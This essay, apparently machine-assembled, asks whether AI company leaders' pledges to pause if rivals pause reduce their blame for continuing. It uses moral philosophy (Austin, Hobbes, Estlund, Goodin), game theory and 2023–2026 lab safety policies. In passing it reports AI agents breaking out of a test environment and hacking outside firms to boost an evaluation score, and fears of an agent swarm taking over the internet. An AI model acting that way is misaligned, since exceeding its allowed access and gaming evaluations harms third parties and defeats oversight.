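# Whether willingness to stop if rivals stop reduces responsibility for building dangerous AI

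## What does a promise to stop if others stop claim, and what could it excuse?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger AI models if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, adding that a halt by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", as Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reports.

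A conditional pledge is a statement that one would stop or slow AI development if specified rivals did too. It differs from a unilateral stop, which doesn't depend on what rivals do. Other heads of AI companies have since made similar statements, and their companies have kept building frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Does their willingness to stop make them less to blame for continuing?

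The question arises only for people who think the AI they are building is dangerous, and many of them do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke of "immense and grave risks" on a World Economic Forum podcast. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which stresses the danger of AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists recent events that caused some of the alarm. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying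 to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Incidents like these show that current systems can do damage nobody asked for. The step from such damage to a catastrophe for humanity depends on a forecast, and anyone who rejects the forecast will see nothing here to excuse, since making a useful product that competitors also make needs no defence. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that the industry is split on whether to slow down. But a company that makes a conditional pledge has said that a general halt would be better than the race, so it can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the danger.

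### Wrong, justified, excused, blamed

People who argue about the pledge tend to treat four questions as one: whether continuing to build is wrong, whether something justifies it, whether the developer has an excuse, and how much blame remains.

Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57) is the classic treatment of the difference between justifications and excuses. Someone accused of doing a bad thing offers a justification if he accepts responsibility but argues that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. He offers an excuse if he admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. In Austin's example, a person who dropped a tea tray could justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp."

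The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgement that someone is morally responsible for bad or wrong behaviour. A justification leaves nothing to blame anyone for, whereas an excuse accepts that the act was wrong but removes some or all of the blame. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (Bruno 2022) gives the standard definition, on which an agent is fully excused for an act if and only if the act was wrong and the agent is not at all culpable for it. Most excuses fall well short of that, and Austin thought the average one gets us only partly out of trouble.

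The sentence "we carry on because our rivals have not stopped" can be either a justification or an excuse. Hassabis's remark that a lone halt would be "no use" is closer to a justification, because if stopping achieves nothing then perhaps nobody had a duty to stop. The petition's signatories, who cite "intense competitive pressure" on every laboratory, sound more as if they are offering an excuse. A speaker who switches between the two gets the benefit of both without having to show that carrying on is the better course, as a justification requires, or admit that it is wrong, as an excuse requires.

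The rivals' conduct and the pledger's willingness to stop are separate facts. Suppose two laboratories are training the same model against the same competitors, who refuse to stop. The head of one would stop if the competitors did, while the head of the other would continue and take advantage of the lack of competition. If the competitors' conduct justifies continuing, it seems to justify both laboratories, and the willingness to stop adds nothing (unless motives alone can make an act wrong, which philosophers dispute). If it doesn't justify continuing, both do wrong, and the willingness can affect only how much we blame each. So the pledge by itself is mostly a possible excuse rather than a justification, and probably a partial excuse.

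Bruno would warn against drawing too sharp a line between excuse and justification. He describes Dudley, a grocer whom mobsters threaten to beat unless he fires a good employee, Ralph. On the standard view, some level of threat must be serious enough to free Dudley from blame but not serious enough to make the firing permissible. Bruno doubts this, and argues that duress, ignorance and compulsion can directly affect what a person is permitted to do. Competitive pressure may well work the same way. If a developer describes the consequences of falling behind as bad enough, its excuse becomes a claim to have acted rightly. Whether pressure from unwilling rivals excuses anyone is a large, separate question. For now it is enough to ask whether a developer who makes such a plea admits a wrong.

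All of this concerns blame for what someone has done, which doesn't settle what they have a duty to do next. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is blameless for the crash but still has to call the ambulance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) calls this second kind forward-looking responsibility. It concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm and stop it recurring, apart from any question of blame. The entry also asks whether people have an obligation to create a collective body when none exists that could act. AI companies describe a similar situation when they say that only an agreement among all of them would help and that no one can enforce it.

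Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, discusses a similar case. Owners of garment factories say that they cannot pay workers more or improve the ventilation, because other operators would undercut them and they are already close to insolvency. Young finds this often plausible, but she still holds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for it, regardless of who is at fault. The comparison is too generous to the AI companies in one respect, because Young's factory owners are small actors with little power over their industry, while the frontier laboratories are few, rich and influential in Washington.

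### Two rankings

Young also mentions the usual argument for state-enforced labour standards, which is that employers who want to be decent no longer need to fear being undersold. The argument depends on such employers existing and on fear being what holds them back. A conditional pledge rests on the same assumption about the pledger, that it wants to stop and is held back by fear of losing to rivals. Two simple games show exactly what this assumption involves.

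In each game you and one rival choose separately whether to stop or to race. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4, the best, to 1, the worst, with yours first. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You stop** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

And here is the assurance game, in which each party prefers that all hold back but would rather not hold back alone:

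| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You stop** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of each side's top two outcomes, because each side ranks both stopping above racing alone instead of below it.

The pledge's value depends on whether the player making it prefers stopping together to racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by racing whatever the rival does (4 against 3 if the rival stops, 2 against 1 if it races), so a player who promises to stop if the rival stops has a reason to break the promise once the rival does. In the assurance game, each player does best by matching the rival's choice, as the conditional pledge describes. Anyone who makes the pledge sincerely is therefore claiming to have the preferences of a player in the assurance game.

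Journalists usually call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* says that the executives admit to being in one, then describes each of them as preferring to slow down but unwilling to do it alone, which fits the assurance game better. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both games have that feature. They differ in whether a laboratory would rather continue while the others stop than have everyone stop, and calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma assumes that it would.

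Even if both sides have the assurance ranking, they may still race. If you think the rival will stop with probability *p*, and the numbers are treated as real values rather than ranks, stopping is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is therefore the better bet only if *p* is above one half. Two companies that both prefer that everyone stops, but each think the other will probably race, end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation puts racing ahead by exactly one point at every value of *p*. More trust doesn't help there, so someone has to change the payoffs, for example by penalising whoever races.

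How sure a perfectly sincere player must be that the rival will stop depends on the stakes. If stopping alone is a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, the player needs to be more than 90 per cent sure before stopping. If racing each other is nearly as bad as stopping alone, worth 1.2 instead of 2, a one-in-six chance that the rival will stop is enough. I think the second case is the awkward one for pledgers.

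 The more dangerous a company says the race is, the less assurance it should need before it stops.

An outside observer can't tell from a race whether the parties are sincere, because everybody races whether both, one or neither of them means the pledge. The pledge is also weak evidence, since even a player who intends to race gains if the rival stops (3 instead of 2 in the assurance game, 4 instead of 2 in the other game) and so has a motive to encourage the rival to stop. Nonzero points out that Hassabis's answer was easy to give, because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon.

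Other evidence about the ranking is mixed. Transformer reported that Amodei, speaking at Davos, said of a slower pace, "I would prefer that", and called it better for the world. But Nonzero quotes a 2023 Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, and a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Someone who expects gains that large might well rank racing alone first. Amodei may have changed his mind, though, and Anthropic's investors may rank the outcomes differently than he does. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, and list profit among the obstacles.

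If both sides are sincere, each is mistaken in believing that the other would not stop. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, asks whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse, and finds philosophers and lawyers divided. Bruno gives the example of Iggy, who sweetens a friend's coffee with sugar that he has no way of knowing is poisoned. Iggy acted wrongly but has an excuse if duty depends on the facts, and did nothing wrong if it depends on the evidence he had. A developer that reasonably but falsely believes its rival would never stop is in Iggy's position, except that Iggy had no reason to test the sugar, while the developer can ask the rival, propose inspections and see how it responds. If the developer has not tried to check its belief, that belief is a weak basis for either a justification or an excuse.

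### How much a pledge commits anyone to

The weakest sort of pledge is a remark about what one would do. An example is Hassabis's "I think so" when Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause. Strictly speaking, that answer commits him only to speaking in favour of a pause, and it doesn't commit Google to anything.

A public commitment with a stated trigger is stronger. It would name the rivals who have to stop, define what counts as stopping, say who checks, and set a deadline for the pledger to follow. Amodei's statement of December 2026 does part of this. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. That names a rival and a standard of proof, but it doesn't specify what China would have to do, or what Anthropic would then do and by when. These details matter because, as *Against strawmanning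 unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues, a conditional pause requires a company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Without a written trigger, the pledger can always find the evidence insufficient. Irving prefers a limited unilateral pause, after which training resumes if nobody follows. In terms of the assurance game, this reduces what a company loses by stopping alone and gives its rival a pause it can observe.

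The strongest sort of conditional pledge is backed by work to get rivals to stop. Amodei put the chance of China joining at "very low" but added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The July petition is a modest example of such work. It asks no company to slow down now, but it does ask Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI. Hassabis also went beyond his Davos remark in July, when he proposed a US-led standards body, described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models from any country would have to pass the body's tests before being deployed in the American market. This is far from a pause, but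 it could supply some of the "minimum standards" that he had said the world would need to agree on, and some of the trust between rivals that a sincere pledger says is missing.

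## What have AI companies said they would do if rivals stopped?

The heads of large AI companies have faced this question since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. Its signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key actors, and to be imposed by governments if the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, discussed the letter soon afterwards on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast. He wondered what a halt at Google would mean if others carried on, and he saw no effective way to pause without governments. These were reasons for Google not to stop first, and he didn't promise that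 it would stop if others did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) raises a different objection to the 2023 proposal, unrelated to rivals. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so a laboratory that stopped wouldn't have known what to do with the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, even a universal halt would have achieved little in 2023.

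### Competitors in the safety policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. According to the research centre GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment didn't depend on what rivals did.

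In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI would make these assessments itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject internal safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

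This clause concerns safeguards. It may release OpenAI from some of its requirements if a rival is careless, but unlike a conditional pledge, it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop building if a rival stops.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if the other companies and the rest of the world also stopped. He didn't explain how anyone would check that they had.

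A month later Anthropic rewrote its policy. The introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's earlier commitment as keeping the risks of its own models acceptably low "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now thinks this focused on the wrong thing, because the risk to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time magazine it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors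 are blazing ahead".

The new policy has two parts. Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever anyone else does, and separately lists what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix then sets out when competitors' conduct would bind it. Most of the appendix concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic at first defined, roughly, as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The commitments are these:

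| Situation | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
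| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These are more definite than anything said at Davos, but they are not a promise to stop if rivals stop. If Anthropic were about to finish a highly capable model and could see that every competitor had halted, it would be in the lead and would have to delay until it had a strong argument for safety. It could then continue building while the others remained stopped.

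If one competitor is close behind and careless while the rest are careful, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that *all* its close competitors have contained the risk. Some readers took the appendix to mean that Anthropic had given up the option of pausing in such cases. Anthropic (2026) replied in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes a little further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it, but it still leaves the decision with Anthropic.

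The two companies' clauses also differ when the evidence is doubtful. OpenAI must confirm a rival's bad conduct before relaxing its safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't tell what the rival is doing. Anthropic commits to delay only once it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has no commitment to delay if it can't tell. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies and will have to use its best judgement. It hopes that competitors will publish evidence of their safety work, as it intends to do.

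People disagree about whether Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise in February or spelled out a condition that had always been there. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a supporter of the change who had pushed for it within the company, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version calls the change "massive" and reads the old text as plainly unconditional, arguing that if Anthropic had meant to bind itself only when others did, it could have written that. Anthropic's phrase "without regard to" supports the commenter's reading of what was promised, though the warning about revision is relevant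 to how long anyone should have expected the promise to last.

### Calls for a collective pause

In March and July 2026, protesters marching under the name Stop the AI Race demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly commit to pausing frontier development if the other major laboratories did the same. This is the simplest form of the conditional pledge. It would fill the gap in Anthropic's appendix because it would require a company to pause for as long as its rivals did, even if the company had a good argument that its own development was safe.

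Anthropic came closer to this in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems meaningfully speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May. The company thought a pause by one company would be easier to achieve than a joint one but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

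The proposal that followed from this was demanding. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, well-resourced frontier laboratories in several countries would have to halt at the same time, on the same terms and with effective verification. The analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. Anthropic thus moved from matching its competitors' safety measures, as in February, to the possibility of everyone halting at once. It called for the world to have that option, which it could do while hoping never to use it.

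*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement of July, relies on the same distinction. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the tools for pacing AI, which it asks Washington to help develop, don't yet exist. According to Fortune, these tools would have to verify that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts have compared the idea to nuclear arms control.

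Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, all of whom have considerable influence over what their companies build. The statement doesn't commit any of them to stop, whether or not the tools become available. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordination. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In an assurance game, such knowledge makes stopping a better choice. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

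### September: slowing without halting

On 12 September 2026, the heads of the largest laboratories publicly agreed with one another within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the laboratory SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote in the evening that the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed working through.

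They were agreeing to a slower pace. Amodei writes that pacing means taking enough time to align models (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and having outside evaluators confirm that the work is done. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he writes. He was alarmed that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked outside companies, he also feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

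His plan has three steps, and each makes a different demand on rivals:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone. Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
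- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as that is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that the lead of American companies over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China, limits how far the democracies can slow down in the second step. If they slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If American laboratories were, hypothetically, nine months ahead, they could together slow down by at most nine months unless China slowed too. Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, which would tend to lengthen the lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed the plan.

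For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to Huamani and Chan. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and a still harder one would limit how fast models can improve themselves. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. Huamani and Chan do not list a complete stop among these agreements.

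Altman said more than Musk. Gupta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* that he also said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Huamani and Chan report that he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. At least some of what he offered therefore didn't depend on rivals. But neither Altman nor Musk specified in his post which companies would have to stop for his own to stop.

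### Two conditions for stopping

Amodei has since made two statements about stopping altogether, less than six weeks apart, and they are easy to run together.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds in brackets after the last reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

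In the later statement, a post on X on 6 December, Amodei gave China a "very low" chance of joining a global pause, "but we should try", and opposed any pause by the US industry without China. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), he thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment. He considered it more realistic for the democracies to hold China back with security rules and export controls, and for China to slow its own work because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted a global halt would last even if the major countries joined.

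Taken literally, the November condition commits Anthropic to stopping if it concludes that AI can't be built safely, even if every competitor carries on. The December condition would allow a pause while Amodei still believed that AI could be built safely, provided that China took part and others could verify it.

"Infeasible" and "very low" are easy to reconcile, but he called a pause undesirable in November and thought one was worth trying for in December. One explanation is that in November he had in mind a pause without China, since China's participation would remove his first reason against it. The benefits of AI would still arrive later, but he may think a year or two of safety research is worth the delay. In September he had written that this much extra time, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He may also have changed his mind.

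The statements are harder to reconcile if Anthropic decides that AI can't be built safely and China carries on. Under the November statement, Anthropic would stop, but under the December statement, the US industry shouldn't pause alone. These are compatible if "we" in November means only Anthropic, which would stop its own development while the rest of the US industry continued. But Anthropic warned about that outcome in February, when it argued that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Its written policy also commits Anthropic to less than the essay does, because "would strongly consider pausing" leaves room to decide against it, unlike "we would stop".

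The November promise is also hard to trigger, because a developer can fail to make its next model safe and still believe that somebody could build AI safely given enough time. Amodei doesn't say in that sentence what evidence would change his mind or whether stopping would include withdrawing models already on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise takes effect only if Anthropic gives up a similar belief.

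### The statements by strength

The table sorts these statements from the weakest pledge to the strongest. Some are not strictly conditional pledges, and the entries show where they fall short. Those who try to get rivals to join them don't always make firmer promises themselves. The employees asked the US government for a serious international effort but committed their own companies to nothing. Anthropic's February clauses are a firmer commitment, but they depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic has no plan to persuade them beyond example and advocacy.

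| Statement | Condition | How anyone would check | What the speaker would then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remark** | | | |
| Pichai, 2023 | Other companies stop and governments take part | Not stated | No promise |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every other big AI company is willing, and ultimately the whole world agrees | Not stated | Advocate a pause |
| Musk, September 2026 | None stated | Not stated | Endorses Amodei's essay |
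| Altman, September 2026 | None stated | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | Pace the frontier, with no promise to halt |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic comes to believe that AI can't be built safely; rivals are irrelevant | Anthropic decides | Stop |
| **Commitment with a stated trigger** | | | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms it and announces any change | Possibly loosen its own requirements |
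| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors have contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic judges the evidence | Delay as needed to reach a standard of safety |
| Amodei, December 2026 (in part) | A global pause that includes China | Verification, by unstated means | Support the pause |
| **Backed by work on rivals** | | | |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier laboratories in several countries halt together | Effective verification | Treat a joint pause as an option |
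| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The world develops tools to slow the whole frontier | The tools themselves, which don't yet exist | No promise |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Other democratic laboratories slow down; China too, for any slowdown longer than the US lead | Evaluators inside each company | Slow down without halting |

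## Are you excused when others are unwilling to stop?

The idea that a duty can depend on whether others accept it too is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government, each with a right to do whatever he thinks necessary to stay alive. Because nobody is safe in that condition, Hobbes derives two rules in chapter 14. The first is that people should seek peace as far as they have hope of getting it. The second is that each should "be willing, when others are so too", to give up his right to everything, keeping only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he may refuse as well, because he would otherwise "expose himself to prey, which no man is bound to".

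In the next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes says that the laws of nature still bind in conscience (*in foro interno*) at all times, but bind outward action (*in foro externo*) only when there is security. He says that a man who keeps all his promises where nobody else does ruins himself, but that a man is seeking war if he breaks the laws despite having enough security that others will keep them towards him.

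So Hobbes excuses only the outward act. Someone who keeps his weapons because his neighbours keep theirs still owes an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards peace. He can fail in this while behaving as a peaceful man would in his place, since Hobbes thinks a man can break a law of conscience even by an act that accords with it, if he believes he is acting against it. On this view, the head of an AI laboratory who would keep racing after everyone else had stopped is already in breach, although a rival who was willing to stop would also be racing in the same position.

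Hobbes also attaches conditions that make his excuse harder to use than it looks:

- **Equal terms.** Nobody entering into peace may keep a right that he would not want everyone else to keep. A promise to hold back only while one stays in the lead doesn't meet this condition.
- **New grounds for fear.** Where no common power can enforce an agreement, Hobbes thinks any reasonable suspicion makes it void, but the suspicion must come from something that happened after the agreement. A laboratory that signed a joint pause with a rival it already distrusted couldn't later cite the old distrust as its reason for leaving.
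- **An outside judge.** Without a government, each person decides whether his own fears are justified. Hobbes doesn't think much of this arrangement, and one of his later laws holds that "no man is a fit Arbitrator in his own cause". OpenAI and Anthropic would both judge for themselves the evidence about competitors that their safety policies depend on.

Hobbes's argument fits AI companies imperfectly. It rests on a person's right to protect his life, but a company that stops alone risks only its business. American laboratories also operate under a government that could enforce an agreement between them, and Hobbes thought that once such a power existed, it was no longer reasonable to fear keeping one's side of an agreement first. The biggest gap is that his argument doesn't cover bystanders. Everyone in Hobbes's war threatens others and is threatened by them, but most of the people whom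 an AI race threatens aren't building anything. A right to stay armed against an armed neighbour doesn't settle what either neighbour owes to those people.

### The doctors who went golfing

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2020) describes a patient who will die, though not painfully, unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound. If the first doctor operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Slice, the surgeon, and Patch, who would stitch the wound, are each going golfing whether or not the other turns up. They both go, and the patient dies.

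It's hard to say which of them did wrong. Slice surely shouldn't cut open a patient whom nobody will stitch, and Patch can't stitch a wound that doesn't exist. Yet many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund sets out three claims that can't all be true:

1. It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
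3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

Two laboratories are in much the same position if each will race whatever the other does and stopping alone would make matters worse, as operating alone would. Anthropic argued in February that stopping alone would do this. If that's wrong and stopping alone would do some good, there is no puzzle, and each laboratory should stop.

Estlund gives up the second claim. He proposes a "Plural Requirement", which applies to a combination of acts and not to any agent. There is such a requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches if three conditions hold: Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, Slice must cut if Patch is going to stitch, and it ought to be the case that both happen. He needs the third condition because the first two hold even when both men are on the golf course. On this account, something has gone morally wrong at the hospital,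 but no particular person has done it.

If Estlund is right, two laboratories can't each be excused by the other's unwillingness to stop, because people may not treat their own or each other's bad conduct simply as a given. He distinguishes requirements that concede some wrongdoing from those that don't. His Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. Since he won't write it, perhaps he ought to decline, but that duty arises only because he is going to violate the original one. Similarly, "we should keep up with our rivals, given that they won't stop" may be true, but only because somebody is failing to do what all of them should do together. Estlund argues in *Replies to critics* (2020) that if justice consisted only of what people should do given how others will behave, institutions designed around a population's intractable, vicious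 racism would simply be just.

### Goodin's three steps

In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), Robert Goodin, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, offers a way to identify the wrongdoers when several people all ought to undertake a joint venture and each has a necessary part in it.

Estlund's first premise is that people are not excused from a duty merely because they are unwilling to do it. In his example, Messy Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Bill is able to stop, so he still has a duty to do so. Nina and Kim are just as selfish and offer the same excuse, but their selfishness doesn't excuse them or Bill, and neither would the same selfishness in everyone else. A company is therefore not excused by the claim that any company would have put its profits first.

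The second premise is that other people's unwillingness might excuse you, but only if you would do your part if they did theirs. If Slice had cancelled his golf and waited in the operating theatre for a colleague who never came, the patient's death would hardly be his fault. In fact, Patch's absence didn't stop Slice from doing anything he would otherwise have done.

Goodin concludes that when everyone is unwilling, no one's unwillingness excuses anyone else. Slice fails the condition in the second premise, so Patch's unwillingness doesn't excuse him, and the same is true of Patch. Without that condition, any two people could escape a shared duty by both refusing to do it.

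This amounts to denying Estlund's third claim. It is sensibly read as saying that each doctor ought to have been ready to do his part, which would have involved turning up at the hospital. It would be absurd to read it as saying that Slice should have operated alone. Similarly, a laboratory fails if it isn't ready to stop with the others, even if stopping alone would have been a mistake.

Another party's refusal can excuse you only for failing to do things that require its participation. A global pause requires China, so China's refusal might excuse a willing American company for the absence of one. It can't excuse the American laboratories for failing to try smaller ventures that don't require China, such as slowing down together for a few months. *Non-ideal accessibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) describes how duties can descend like this. Peter ought to give 10 per cent of his salary to charity.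 If the most he will give is 9 per cent, he ought to give 9, and if the most he will give is 8, he ought to give 8. A developer with an excuse for not stopping must still ask what the next best option is, which might be slower training or stronger safeguards.

Goodin has also argued, in a talk described by Stockholm University, that we have a general duty to let other people do their duty, but no general duty to help them do it. He thinks we owe the duty to let them mainly to the people their duty concerns. If he is right, a laboratory that refuses to join a pause also does wrong by preventing a willing rival from doing its part, and this mainly wrongs the public rather than the rival.

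Goodin's use of "excuse" is somewhat ambiguous. In the standard sense, which Bruno gives, an excuse presupposes a wrong. But if others' unwillingness excuses you *from doing* something, you seem to have no duty left to breach, and your conduct looks justified. Your willingness to stop would then affect whether continuing to build is wrong, as well as how much blame it deserves. If two laboratories were training the same model against the same competitors, and only one was willing to stop if the others did, only the unwilling one would be acting wrongly. It's odd for the rightness of an act to depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Most alternatives to Goodin's view avoid this by finding the fault somewhere other than in the individual act.

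### Blaming the group, the procedure or the character

The philosopher Frank Jackson's work suggests an alternative, that each person acted rightly but the group acted wrongly. Lawford-Smith credits him with the technique of resolving apparent conflicts between duties by asking which set of options is being compared. While Patch is golfing, Slice's best option is to leave the patient alone, but the best option open to the two of them together is to operate. The same reasoning lets us say that each laboratory is right to race, given that the other is racing, but that the industry as a whole is acting wrongly.

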